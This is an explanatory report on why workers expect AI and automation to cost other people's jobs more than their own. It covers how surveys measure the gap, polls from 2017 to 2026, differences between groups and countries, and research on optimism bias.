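# Why workers expect automation to cost other people's jobs more than their own

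## What the self-other gap is and how surveys measure it

Most workers in the United States expect artificial intelligence (AI) to leave fewer jobs for people, but most are not worried about their own. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, found that 70% thought advances in AI would probably lead to "a decrease in the number of job opportunities". Of the 800 respondents who had jobs, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 69% were not. Workers also expected the decrease (71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers), so the difference is not explained by students and pensioners in the full sample. These percentages imply that at least about four in ten workers expected fewer jobs overall but were not concerned about their own.

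The self-other gap is the difference between what people forecast for their own job and what they forecast for other people's jobs. An own-job forecast is the chance a worker gives of losing her job to automation, or how worried she says she is about it. A general forecast is what she expects for other workers, her industry or the whole economy. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, list earlier studies that found a similar gap for other risks. People thought themselves less likely than others to have a car accident, fall victim to a crime, become ill or have an unwanted pregnancy.

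Psychologists call it comparative optimism when people rate their own risk below that of others, whether or not they are correct. A window cleaner who thinks AI threatens her job less than the average worker's is comparatively optimistic, and quite possibly right. The term "unrealistic optimism" applies only when a suitable benchmark, such as the actual rate of job loss among people like her, shows the optimism to be mistaken. Many writers use the two terms and "optimistic bias" interchangeably, which implies that comparative optimism is always mistaken.

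### The direct and indirect methods

Researchers measure comparative optimism in two ways. In the direct method, they ask respondents a single question about how likely an event is to happen to them compared with other people of their age and sex. Respondents typically answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than most people) to +3 (much more likely), with the average person at the midpoint. A group is comparatively optimistic about an unwelcome event if its mean answer is below the midpoint. In the indirect method, researchers ask two questions, one about the respondent's own chance and one about the average person's, each on a scale of 1 to 7 or 0 to 100, and subtract one answer from the other.

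For jobs, the indirect measure is

G = q − p

where p is the stated chance of losing one's own job and q is the forecast share of comparable workers who will lose theirs. Take a bookkeeper who puts her chance of losing her job to AI within five years at 10%, and who expects 30% of bookkeepers to lose theirs in the same way over the same period. Her p is 10%, her q is 30%, and G is 20 percentage points. In her view thirty of every hundred bookkeepers will go, and her own odds of being among them are one in ten. If G were zero she would see herself as typical, and a negative G would mean that she thought herself in more danger than her colleagues.

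G should be reported with p and q, because the same gap can reflect very different expectations. A second bookkeeper with a p of 60% and a q of 80% also has a G of 20 points, but he expects to be out of work. A change in G can likewise come from a change in either p or q. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reexamined data from two experiments in which psychologists had induced a happy or a neutral mood in students, who then rated their own risk of various misfortunes and the typical student's. The happy students rated their own risk about the same as the neutral students did, but they rated the typical student's risk higher, which widened the gap. If the experimenters had asked students to compare the two risks directly, they would have seen only the wider gap. A growing gap among workers could similarly mean that they feel more secure or that they have become more pessimistic about everyone else.

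Still, the direct method needs only one question instead of two, and people who are not used to numerical scales find it easier. It also ensures that respondents compare the same event over the same time period, whereas with the indirect method the questionnaire writer has to make the two questions match. According to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, some evidence suggests that direct questions produce larger gaps, as do scales with few answer options. *When and why people are comparatively optimistic about future health risks* (2011), a survey of 259 local residents, used both methods on the same people. Their direct answers depended more on how common a health risk was, and their indirect answers more on how severe it was. If the same holds for work, which would need to be tested, a spread of AI layoffs could change people's answers to direct questions but barely affect their answers to indirect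 ones.

With either method, one person's answer is weak evidence of bias, because some people really are safer than average. Researchers therefore usually look for bias in whole groups, since not everyone can be at below-average risk. To establish who is wrong, they need data on actual risks.

### Matching the two questions

The subtraction q − p makes sense only if both questions cover the same event, cause, time horizon and population. A mismatch in any of these can produce a gap in the data even if respondents see no difference between their own risk and other people's.

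A difference in time horizon can create an apparent gap by itself. Suppose a bookkeeper believes that every bookkeeper, herself included, runs a 10% risk of losing the job to AI in each five-year period. Over twenty years that risk compounds to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A pollster who asks about her own job over five years and about bookkeepers in general over twenty will record answers of 10% and 34%, an apparent gap of 24 points, even though she thinks her own risk is exactly average. Horizons in published surveys differ by this much. The polling firm Gallup asks workers about their own job over the next five years. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in several countries, uses a ten-year horizon for workers' own jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers to a more general question, whether AI will lead to fewer jobs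 in the country over twenty years.

Population matters because "other people" can mean a colleague or the whole human race. A Polish survey described in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* asked respondents to rate the risk from AI (of all kinds, not only to jobs) for themselves and those close to them, for someone in their city, for a citizen of the country and for a person somewhere in the world. The rating rose with each step outward, so the size of the gap depends partly on which "others" the pollster picks. The choice also affects what the gap means. A nurse who thinks her job is safer than those of "workers generally" may believe only that nursing is safer than most work, not that she is safer than other nurses. That is why q in the formula refers to comparable workers.

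Questions about a worker's own job and questions about other people's jobs can also name different causes of job loss. The Gallup question covers "new technology, automation, robots or AI", while many general questions mention AI alone. A worker whose employer is close to bankruptcy may put her overall chance of losing her job at 50% and her chance of losing it to software at 2%. Only the 2% is comparable with her estimate of other people's job losses to software.

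Most polls ask about different events in the two questions, pairing some version of "are you worried about your job?" with some version of "will there be fewer jobs?". Quinnipiac University, for example, asks what people expect to happen to the number of job opportunities and how concerned they are that their own job will become obsolete. Neither question gives a time horizon. These differences can create an apparent gap where none exists. If a hundred workers all believe that AI will eliminate 5% of jobs, and all put their own risk at 5%, G is zero for every one of them. All hundred would say that AI will reduce the number of jobs, but most may well say that they aren't concerned about their own, because a 5% risk is small. The poll would seem to show that everyone expects job losses and hardly anyone expects to be affected, even though these workers see no difference between their own risk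 and other people's.

The 70% and 30% are shares of people who hold an opinion, whereas p and q are sizes of a risk, so the 40-point difference between the poll results is not G. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, took the results as a sign that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. She may well be right, but the answers to these two questions are not enough to establish it.

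Some surveys match the two questions more closely. The economist Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a Pew survey from December 2022 in which employed adults judged the impact of AI over the next twenty years, first on workers generally and then on themselves. The questions match in cause, time horizon and answer options, but the "major impact" that respondents predicted could be a dismissal, new duties or a raise. Ford labels these answers "concern", although respondents did not say they were concerned. Polls that do ask about lost jobs tend to have other mismatches. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI?* (2026) compares Gallup's five-year question about workers' own jobs with a Fox News poll, also with a five-year horizon, in which about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The Fox News question is about the net number of jobs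 in the economy, which can hold steady when some people lose their jobs and others get new ones.

### Job loss and its neighbours

Displacement means losing a job because a machine or software now does the work. Surveys often combine it with AI's other effects on work. A worker may keep her job but see its tasks change, or keep the same job and tasks but earn less because her skill has become cheaper. Employers may also stop hiring. When a support team shrinks from twenty to fifteen because the manager does not replace people who leave, nobody on the team is displaced, but there are five fewer openings for people outside it. Someone with a job can therefore expect fewer "job opportunities" and still feel safe in her own position without contradiction.

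Some questionnaires distinguish between these outcomes. Gallup (2023) asked 491 employed adults separate questions about whether they worried about reduced benefits, lower wages, shorter hours, a layoff, and their job becoming obsolete because of technology. Pew Research Center has asked workers how they think AI use in the workplace will affect their own job opportunities in the long run. Their answers are forecasts about themselves, but they concern future prospects rather than the current job, so they cannot be used as a substitute for p.

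Worry combines the chance of an event with how much it would hurt, so questions about worry don't measure probability either. A parent with a mortgage may worry a lot about a 5% risk that hardly bothers a colleague close to retirement. In Gallup's 2023 survey, 22% of respondents worried that technology would make their job obsolete, and 20% worried about being laid off. The two-point difference is within sampling error for 491 respondents. But a layoff for any reason is at least as likely as one caused by technology, so even equal percentages would be strange if people were reporting probabilities.

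Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers in September 2026 worried that technology could make their job obsolete. Earlier that year, in the figures Fortune reports, 18% said it was very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Some of that difference may reflect a real change between the surveys. Only about 3% to 4% have chosen "very likely" in most of Gallup's survey waves since 2023. Any of these figures could be quoted as "the share of workers who fear for their jobs". None of them gives p directly, because "somewhat likely" may mean 20% to one respondent and 60% to another.

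Exposure, a measure used in studies of occupations, is the extent to which AI could perform or change an occupation's tasks. It is often mistaken for a forecast of job loss. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) cites an estimate that 24% of clerical tasks are highly exposed to generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like), compared with 1% to 4% of other tasks. This is a share of tasks, so it does not mean that 24% of clerks will lose their jobs. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain conclude that generative AI typically supports people's work more than it replaces it.

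Automatability is a narrower measure, the share of an occupation's core tasks that existing technology could perform in full. Germany's Institute for Employment Research publishes these figures in an online tool, the Job-Futuromat. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on how employers plan for AI, some respondents saw the tool's values for occupations such as tax clerk and auditor next to their own guesses. The paper includes a warning that the tool measures whether tasks could technically be automated, not whether they have been, and does not predict job loss.

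A job's automatability is very different from the worker's chance of losing it. If software could do seven of a tax clerk's ten core tasks, her automatability is 70%. For her to lose her job, her employer must first buy the software and find a lawful way to use it. The hours saved must then add up to a whole post, demand for tax advice must not grow enough to fill them again, and the employer must choose to dismiss someone instead of waiting for a resignation. Automatability also describes only present technology, so a low score doesn't mean a job is safe for the next decade, and a high score doesn't mean dismissal is near. If the clerk estimates her own chance of losing her job at 10%, the 70% score doesn't show that she is complacent, because the two figures measure different things.

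These distinctions matter because economists and officials may read worker surveys as an early indicator of AI's effect on employment, and the general forecast gives a much darker picture than the own-job one. Beliefs about who is at risk may also shape public support for safeguards such as retraining programmes and regulation. Workers' views of their own risk may determine whether they train, save or look for another job while still employed. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University, commented on the Polish survey in Poland Insight that people can accept AI's dangers as real and still see no need to act, because they expect the harm to fall on someone else.

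## How large the gap is among workers

In December 2025, about one in ten American workers was strongly worried about losing their own job to AI, while six in ten expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. These figures come from *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The researchers added questions to a monthly online survey that the New York Fed runs with a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads. Respondents rated their agreement with the sentence "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those who chose 4 or 5 as strongly worried. That share rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later.

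The 50-point difference is large considering that the "others" work in the respondent's own industry. But workers are counted much more easily in the 60% than in the 10%. Anyone who expects some AI layoffs, in an industry that may employ millions, counts towards the 60%, while a worker who chose 3 on the worry scale does not count towards the 10%. Bracha and colleagues also used a broader measure that added workers who worried about lower wages, and those who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI. This raised the share to 18%, up from about 11% in 2024 but still 42 points below the industry figure.

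The thresholds were the same in every industry, so they cannot easily explain why the gap was much wider in some than in others. In educational services, 2% of workers were concerned about their own job and 30% expected layoffs or fewer jobs in the industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%. The two groups felt about equally safe in their own jobs, but their expectations for their industries differed by 35 points. One possible reason is that an industry contains many occupations, so a truck driver may expect a freight company to replace its dispatchers with software but keep its drivers. The samples for single industries are small, so some of the difference may be noise.

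Concern about one's own job was highest in consumer services (23%), leisure services (21%) and firm services (15%), and workers there were also more pessimistic than most about their industry. Many of them also expected AI to create jobs (37% in consumer services, 55% in leisure services and 54% in firm services). The 60% who expected layoffs or fewer workers therefore include people who also expected new jobs and may not have expected a net loss.

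Bracha and colleagues also asked workers whether AI had made them more productive, and compared the answers with their fear of job loss. Fear was higher among workers near the middle of the scale than among those who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. Among workers who had some contact with AI, the estimated chance of being concerned about their job was 6.4% for those who strongly disagreed that it had made them more productive, 21.2% for those who neither agreed nor disagreed, and 6.1% for those who strongly agreed. These estimates allow for differences in income, location, industry, age, education and gender.

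The economists' explanation is that workers at the bottom of the scale have jobs in which AI is hard to use, and they had handed over hardly any tasks to it. Workers at the top had handed over some tasks and could spend the time on other, possibly more valuable work. Those in the middle used AI for part of their job but got little out of it, and they were the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations at work (19%, against 2% at the bottom and 9% at the top). The data cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that people who fear AI give it less credit for helping them. Only 6% of the workers in this analysis were in the top group, so the estimate for them is based on few people.

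Bracha and colleagues checked their results against a Census Bureau survey of businesses. In industries where more firms reported that AI had performed tasks previously done by employees, more workers expected greater use of AI for such tasks. In industries where more firms reported that AI had supplemented employees' work, more workers reported productivity gains. Both correlations were statistically significant. Workers thus seem to have a fair idea of how their industry uses AI. This makes the survey more credible, but it doesn't show whether workers' forecasts of job loss are accurate.

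### The 2026 polls

Other recent surveys give very different figures for workers' fears about their own jobs, largely because they ask different questions. The polling firm Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people in the US labour force for its *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), conducted on behalf of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, probably from 2025, since it asked about earnings in 2024. A poll in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) asked about the whole household.

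Gallup's 27% comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,200 adults, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Sputnik. Gallup's other figure, the 18% who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years, dates from February 2026 and was up from 15% in 2025, according to the news site LatestLY.

The table separates questions about worry from questions about what respondents expect to happen and how likely they think it is.

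| Type of question | Survey | Respondents and date | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, own job | Bracha and colleagues | US workers in a panel of about 1,300, December 2025 | 4 or 5 out of 5 for "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | 10% |
| Worry, own job | Quinnipiac University | 800 employed US adults, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "may make your job obsolete" | 30% |
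| Worry, own job | Saad (Gallup) | US workers, August 2026 | Worried that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% |
| Worry, household | Reuters | US adults, June 2026 | Worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% |
| Expectation, own job | Ipsos | 1,309 employed US adults, June 2026 | "AI will replace my job" | 6% |
| Expectation, own career | Economic Innovation Group | Over 1,500 US workers, probably 2025 | AI is a threat that "could harm" their career opportunities or job satisfaction | 24% |
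| Likelihood, own job | Gallup, in LatestLY | US workers, February 2026 | Likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years | 18% |
| Likelihood, own job | *What is Work For?* | 7,106 workers in four countries, June and July 2026 | Certain, very likely or somewhat likely that AI will replace their job within ten years | 37% |
| Expectation, own industry | Bracha and colleagues | As above | AI-related layoffs or fewer workers | 60% |
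| Expectation, all workers | Ipsos | 1,533 people in the US labour force, June 2026 | AI will make the worker experience worse, "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers" | 67% |
| Expectation, all jobs | Economic Innovation Group | As above | AI is "a threat to significantly reduce the availability or quality of jobs" | 42% |
| Expectation, all jobs | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | AI will probably reduce the number of job opportunities | 70% |
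| Expectation, all jobs | Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years | 71% |

None of the pollsters asked respondents how worried they were for others or how likely the average worker was to lose their job, so no pair of rows gives q − p. Only Ipsos and the Economic Innovation Group asked respondents what they expected for both their own jobs and other people's.

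The Ipsos poll has the widest gap in the table, at 61 points, partly because its two questions are not directly comparable. The general question covers both job losses and greater pressure on workers, while the own-job figure counts only workers who expect AI to replace their job. Another 24% chose separate answers saying that AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling. Including them raises the own-job figure to 30% and narrows the gap to 37 points.

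The general question also offered only two answers, better or worse, while the own-job question included a third, "AI won't affect my job", which 34% of workers chose. Leaving out everyone who expected no effect or skipped the question gives 69% who expect harm to workers in general and 47% who expect harm to themselves, a gap of 22 points. This last step may go too far, because believing that AI won't affect one's own job could itself be comparative optimism. Even so, the answer options could account for between 24 and 39 of the original 61 points.

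Ipsos also asked people about AI's impact on their own line of work, and 28% called it negative and 36% positive. Young and Mendez, in *What workers are saying about AI*, point out that workers are much less negative about their own line of work than about the workforce as a whole. However, the first question was about AI's impact now, while the workforce question was about its future impact. A worker who expects trouble in five years could answer "positive" to the first and "worse" to the second without thinking her own field will fare better than others.

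The size of the gap in the Quinnipiac poll depends heavily on which workers count as concerned. Only 10% of workers were very concerned about their own job, 20% were somewhat concerned, 21% were "not so concerned" and 48% were not concerned at all. By comparison, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities. The gap is 60 points if only the very concerned count, 40 if the somewhat concerned are included, and 19 if the "not so concerned" are included too. The 40-point figure is the usual one and a reasonable choice.

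In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, 24% of respondents called AI a threat to their own career, while 42% called it a threat to jobs in general. The wording makes this gap harder to dismiss, because it should make the personal answer easier to give. Respondents could choose that answer if AI merely "could harm" their opportunities or job satisfaction, whereas the threat to jobs in general had to be significant. Still, if AI really threatened a quarter of careers, the other three quarters of workers could correctly see a threat to jobs in general and none to themselves.

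Very little of the 18-point difference comes from optimism about AI. 31% saw it as an opportunity for their own career, and 28% saw it as an opportunity for workers in general. The neutral answer, that AI probably "evens out", was chosen by 38% for their own careers and 24% for jobs overall. So most of the gap in this survey comes from people who think AI will not make much difference to them.

People also report much more worry when the question includes others in their household. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, roughly twice the share of workers who worry about their own job in Gallup's survey. A household may contain several workers, and a retired parent with no job to lose can worry about a son's. The result suggests that the low figures for "my job" don't reflect a general lack of worry about people close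 to home, though the two polls also differ in sample and wording.

### Trends since 2017

Workers have become more worried about their own jobs, but the public has also become more pessimistic about everyone else's. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked the same questions in both polls, the share of workers concerned about their own job rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, while the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The difference between the two widened from 35 to 40 points, but a change of that size could easily be chance, because the latest poll included only about 800 workers and their answers have a margin of error of 4.3 points. The safer conclusion is that workers' concern about their own jobs has not caught up with the public's pessimism about other people's.

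Own-job worry did grow faster relative to where it started, by about 43% against 25% for general expectations. Once 70% of people expect fewer jobs, only 30% are left who could change their minds, so the difference between the two poll figures will eventually have to shrink if own-job worry keeps rising. A smaller difference would not by itself show that workers had stopped seeing themselves as safer than others.

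Workers' worry about their own jobs has risen unevenly over the longer term. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* puts the share of worried workers at 13% to 17% from 2017 to 2021, 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30%. In both series, worry was flat or slightly down in the two years to 2025, while AI systems improved greatly, and then jumped within a year. The doubling that Bracha and colleagues found between December 2024 and December 2025 fits this timing.

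In 2024, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, according to Pew Research Center. By June 2026, 71% did. The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%. Pew did not ask these respondents about their own jobs.

The gap predates today's chatbots. In July 2017 the news site Quartz surveyed 1,600 of its readers in 84 countries. Route Fifty (2017) reports that 90% thought automation would eliminate up to half of all jobs within five years, and 91% saw no risk to their own. These readers chose to take part and were hardly typical workers, and "up to half" could include quite small losses. The Pew survey that Ford analysed, from December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT, had a better sample. *Pew survey* (2023), a blog post on the results, reports that 62% of Americans expected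 a major impact on workers in general and 28% expected one on themselves, a difference of 34 points.

### Studies built to measure the gap

Most pollsters find the gap incidentally, when they ask about both the economy and the respondent's own job, but some researchers have set out to measure it. Barrera-Jimenez, Arroyo-Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, asked 201 people how AI would affect their own job and other people's jobs. They tested for two easily confused biases. They use "invulnerability bias" to mean expecting AI to have a larger impact on others' jobs than on one's own, and "optimism bias by type of impact" to mean expecting the impact on one's own job to be more positive than the impact on others' jobs.

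Respondents expected AI to have a bigger impact on other people's jobs than on their own. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each person's two answers to see whether they lean one way, confirmed this. But only 31.8% thought AI's impact would be more positive on their own job than on others' jobs. This agrees with the Economic Innovation Group's results, in which workers were far more likely to call AI neutral for their own career than for jobs in general, but hardly more likely to call it an opportunity. In both studies, people seem to expect AI to leave them unaffected more than they expect to gain from it.

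The study can't show how common this is among workers in general, because Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues recruited participants through social media and took whoever responded. The word "bias" also implies that the respondents were mistaken, which the study did not test.

In the Polish survey, which asked a representative sample about AI's dangers for oneself, one's city, one's country and the world, the pattern held across most groups. Age, education and professional status made little difference to how people compared themselves with others, Poland Insight reports. Women saw more risk from AI than men did, but the risk they saw also grew with distance. Muniak, the psychologist, concludes that the pattern reflects a general way of thinking about uncertain risks rather than people's particular interests or circumstances. That may be true of AI's dangers taken together, but it is harder to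 extend to job loss, where the risk depends heavily on a person's occupation. Because the survey covered all of AI's dangers together, it does not measure how big the gap is for jobs.

Neither study compares workers with their colleagues. *Other People's Problems*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes two surveys that come closer. In one, people in the music industry rate how much AI threatens their own jobs and others' jobs within the creative industry. In the other, undergraduates rate the threat to their own academic skills and to those of other students. Based partly on interviews, the researchers predicted that participants would rate their own risk significantly lower than their colleagues' or peers'. They were still collecting data when they submitted the abstract, and early results gave the prediction only preliminary support. If the prediction holds up, the result will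 be more informative than most of the polls, because believing that music is a safe trade would not explain why a musician thinks other musicians are at greater risk.

### Differences between groups of workers

White-collar workers are more worried about their own jobs than blue-collar workers, but the two groups have similar views of the wider job market. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, while 71% and 73% expected fewer job opportunities. The gap between the general and personal answers was therefore 39 points for white-collar workers and 51 for blue-collar workers. Sixty percent of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all about their own job. The Ipsos poll, which used a stricter question, shows little sign of this divide, with 7% of white-collar workers expecting AI to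 replace them, compared with 6% of all workers.

Education once made a clearer difference to workers' concern about their own jobs than it does now. According to HR Dive's report on Gallup data, the share of college-educated workers who worried that technology would make their job obsolete rose from only 8% in 2021 to a fifth in 2023, which accounted for most of the increase among all workers. Among the Boston Fed's respondents, nobody with a doctorate or professional degree was concerned in 2024, but a year later 14% of those with doctorates and more than 11% of those with professional degrees were concerned. A panel of 1,300 contains few such people, so a handful of answers could account for much of the change. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 30% of workers were concerned about their jobs whether or not they had a four-year degree, although those without one were more often very concerned (12%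 against 7%).

Income and race matter more in the Ipsos survey results reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, twice the share among high earners, as did 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers. The expectation that AI would make work worse across the economy barely varied by race, education or income. The gap is therefore narrower for low earners and Black workers because they are more pessimistic about their own jobs.

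In the same survey, 41% of unemployed respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed respondents. Questions about "your job" can make the workforce look more confident than it is because they leave out unemployed people, including any who may already have lost a job to software.

Results by age are contradictory. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, 34% of respondents aged 18 to 44 worried that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of older respondents, according to Sputnik. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 26% of workers from Generation Z, the youngest group, had this concern, compared with 35% of baby boomers. Yet 81% of Generation Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, more than any other generation. The gap between the general and personal answers was 55 points for Generation Z and 31 for baby boomers. Young workers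 may be very pessimistic about the job market they are entering but fairly relaxed about the jobs they have. However, the poll included few workers from each generation, and the boomer gap compares all adults of that generation, many of them retired, with the minority who still work.

Surveys disagree about whether AI use goes with more or less worry about jobs. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, people who did not use AI were 31 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to jobs in general and 18 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career, so the gap between the two answers was 13 points wider among non-users. Gallup found that employees who used AI frequently were more afraid of displacement, except in workplaces with well-structured management practices.

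These findings may be compatible. The Economic Innovation Group counted anyone who used AI for work or at home, and asked about harm to careers and job satisfaction. Gallup looked at frequent users and asked about job elimination. The hump that Bracha and colleagues found suggests that "users" include both people who are thriving with AI and people who feel squeezed by it, so a survey's result may depend on its mix of the two. Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI had a smaller gap between their own job and others'. These people may worry less about others, as the users in the Economic Innovation Group's survey did, or more about themselves, as Gallup's frequent users did. Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues also found the largest gaps in healthcare, law and public administration, and smaller ones in technology jobs.

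The gap is also wider among workers who are more pessimistic in general. The Economic Innovation Group asked workers whether America still values hard work, whether good jobs are hard to find and whether they were satisfied with their career. For each question, workers who gave the gloomier answer were 18 to 26 points more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs, but only 9 to 15 points more likely to see it as a threat to their own career. These beliefs accounted for nearly half of the variation that the group's statistical model could explain, while characteristics such as age, income, sex and occupation accounted for about a sixth. Workers' forecasts about AI's effect on jobs in general may therefore partly reflect their mood about the economy.

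### Differences between countries

The direction of the gap varies by country. Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind who wrote *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. British and American workers judged AI to be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and especially Indian workers judged the reverse.

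Jacobs averaged answers to several questions into each of two scores, which run from 0 (minimum threat) to 4. The personal score covers how likely respondents thought AI was to replace or significantly change their job within ten years, and how they expected it to affect the quality and number of jobs in their industry. The societal score covers how they expected AI to affect the quality and number of jobs nationally, the economy, the country's politics and the country in general.

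Because of how he built these scores, the comparison is only partly about displacement. A worker who expects AI to change her job greatly for the better still gets a higher personal threat score. In India, people who used AI at work scored higher on personal threat and lower on societal threat, as we would expect if their own work had changed and they were not unhappy about the technology. The personal score also includes questions about the worker's industry, which could hide a gap like the one Bracha and colleagues found, where workers were calm about their own jobs but pessimistic about their industry. Fear that AI will damage politics also raises a person's societal score, whatever she thinks about jobs.

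The reversal also means different things in the two countries. Danish workers had the lowest fear that AI would replace them, and optimists about its effect on the economy outnumbered pessimists by 24 percentage points. Danes felt fairly safe themselves, but their personal score was still above the societal one because they worried even less about the country. In Britain, by contrast, pessimists about AI's effect on jobs outnumbered optimists by 36 points. Indian respondents were more worried about themselves, and 27% named AI-enabled automation as the single greatest threat to their career over the next decade. But Jacobs surveyed them online, and 77% had a university degree and 84% a white-collar job, so they are a poor guide to Indian workers as a whole.

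Across the four countries, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The order was the same in Quinnipiac's poll. People who valued their job mainly for pay were the most anxious about AI's effect on society, while those who valued it mainly for status or the company of colleagues were more concerned about their own job.

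*Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, from the University of Exeter, reports on a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including Germany, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. People were sharply divided over what generative AI meant for their own job security, and the divisions followed much the same social lines in each country.

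## Why people judge their own jobs safer

Several habits of judgement, or sound knowledge of her own job, could lead a worker to rate it safer than other people's. These explanations are easy to confuse because they all predict that result, but they differ on what should make the gap between the two ratings grow or shrink. They also differ on whether she is too hopeful about herself, too gloomy about everyone else, or not mistaken at all.

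### Motivated belief

In the late 1970s the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. The list included good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and bad ones, such as getting lung cancer or having a heart attack before 40. Weinstein reported in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) that the students, on average, thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. If they had all judged correctly, their answers should have roughly cancelled out.

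Many psychologists took this as evidence that people believe what they would like to be true. Ford summarises economists' version of this idea, in which beliefs affect how people feel now, so a comforting belief has some value even if it leads to worse decisions later. A bookkeeper who is sure her job is safe sleeps well now, but if she is wrong, she will be worse off years later for not having retrained.

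Workers can hold motivated beliefs about their jobs without ignoring the evidence. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a computational study of how people revise forecasts, describes people as demanding stronger evidence for unwelcome information than for welcome information. A legal translator who reads that AI makes mistakes in contracts may accept this at once. If she reads that agencies are cutting translators' rates, she may look for reasons why legal translation is different, and she will probably find some.

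If people judge their own jobs safer to reassure themselves, the gap between the risk they see for others and for themselves should be widest among those with the most to lose, who have the strongest motive. Workers should also rate their own jobs as safer than those of colleagues in the same occupation by more than the facts justify.

The evidence for a motive is weaker than Weinstein's result suggests. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies designed to exclude statistical artefacts that can make unbiased people look optimistic. They found no optimism. In two of the studies, participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. If that holds for work, a worker who dreads dismissal might overestimate her risk.

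### Good news and bad news

If workers are too optimistic about their jobs, years of headlines about AI have not corrected them. One proposed explanation is that people learn more from good news than from bad. *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) tested this on 19 people in a brain scanner. Participants estimated their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for someone living in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again.

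Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more when the average was better than they had expected than when it was worse. For each additional percentage point between the first estimate and the average, participants moved about 0.72 points if the news was good and 0.33 if it was bad. They remembered the good and bad statistics equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

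A small difference of this kind can make people's estimates less accurate on average after they learn a true statistic. Suppose two bookkeepers put their chances of losing their jobs to AI at 50% and 10%, and then learn that the true figure for people like them is 30%. If the first moves 0.72 of the way towards that figure and the second moves 0.33 of the way, their new estimates are about 36% and 17%. Their average has fallen from 30%, which was correct, to about 26%.

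The self-other gap would widen if people learned about others' risks more evenhandedly than about their own. Garrett and Sharot (2014) found evidence for this in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. Participants' tendency to update more on good news than on bad was robust for estimates of their own risk, but their prior beliefs could explain it for estimates of the population's risk. Bad news about AI would then raise people's estimates of the risk to other workers' jobs more than their estimates of the risk to their own.

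Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the asymmetry was a statistical artefact, partly because the same number can be bad news by one standard and good news by another. A bookkeeper might put her own risk at 10% and other bookkeepers' at 30%. If she learns that the true figure for bookkeepers is 20%, the original scoring counts this as bad news because it is above her own 10%. But it is below the 30% she expected for other bookkeepers, so to her it is good news, and she should lower her own estimate.

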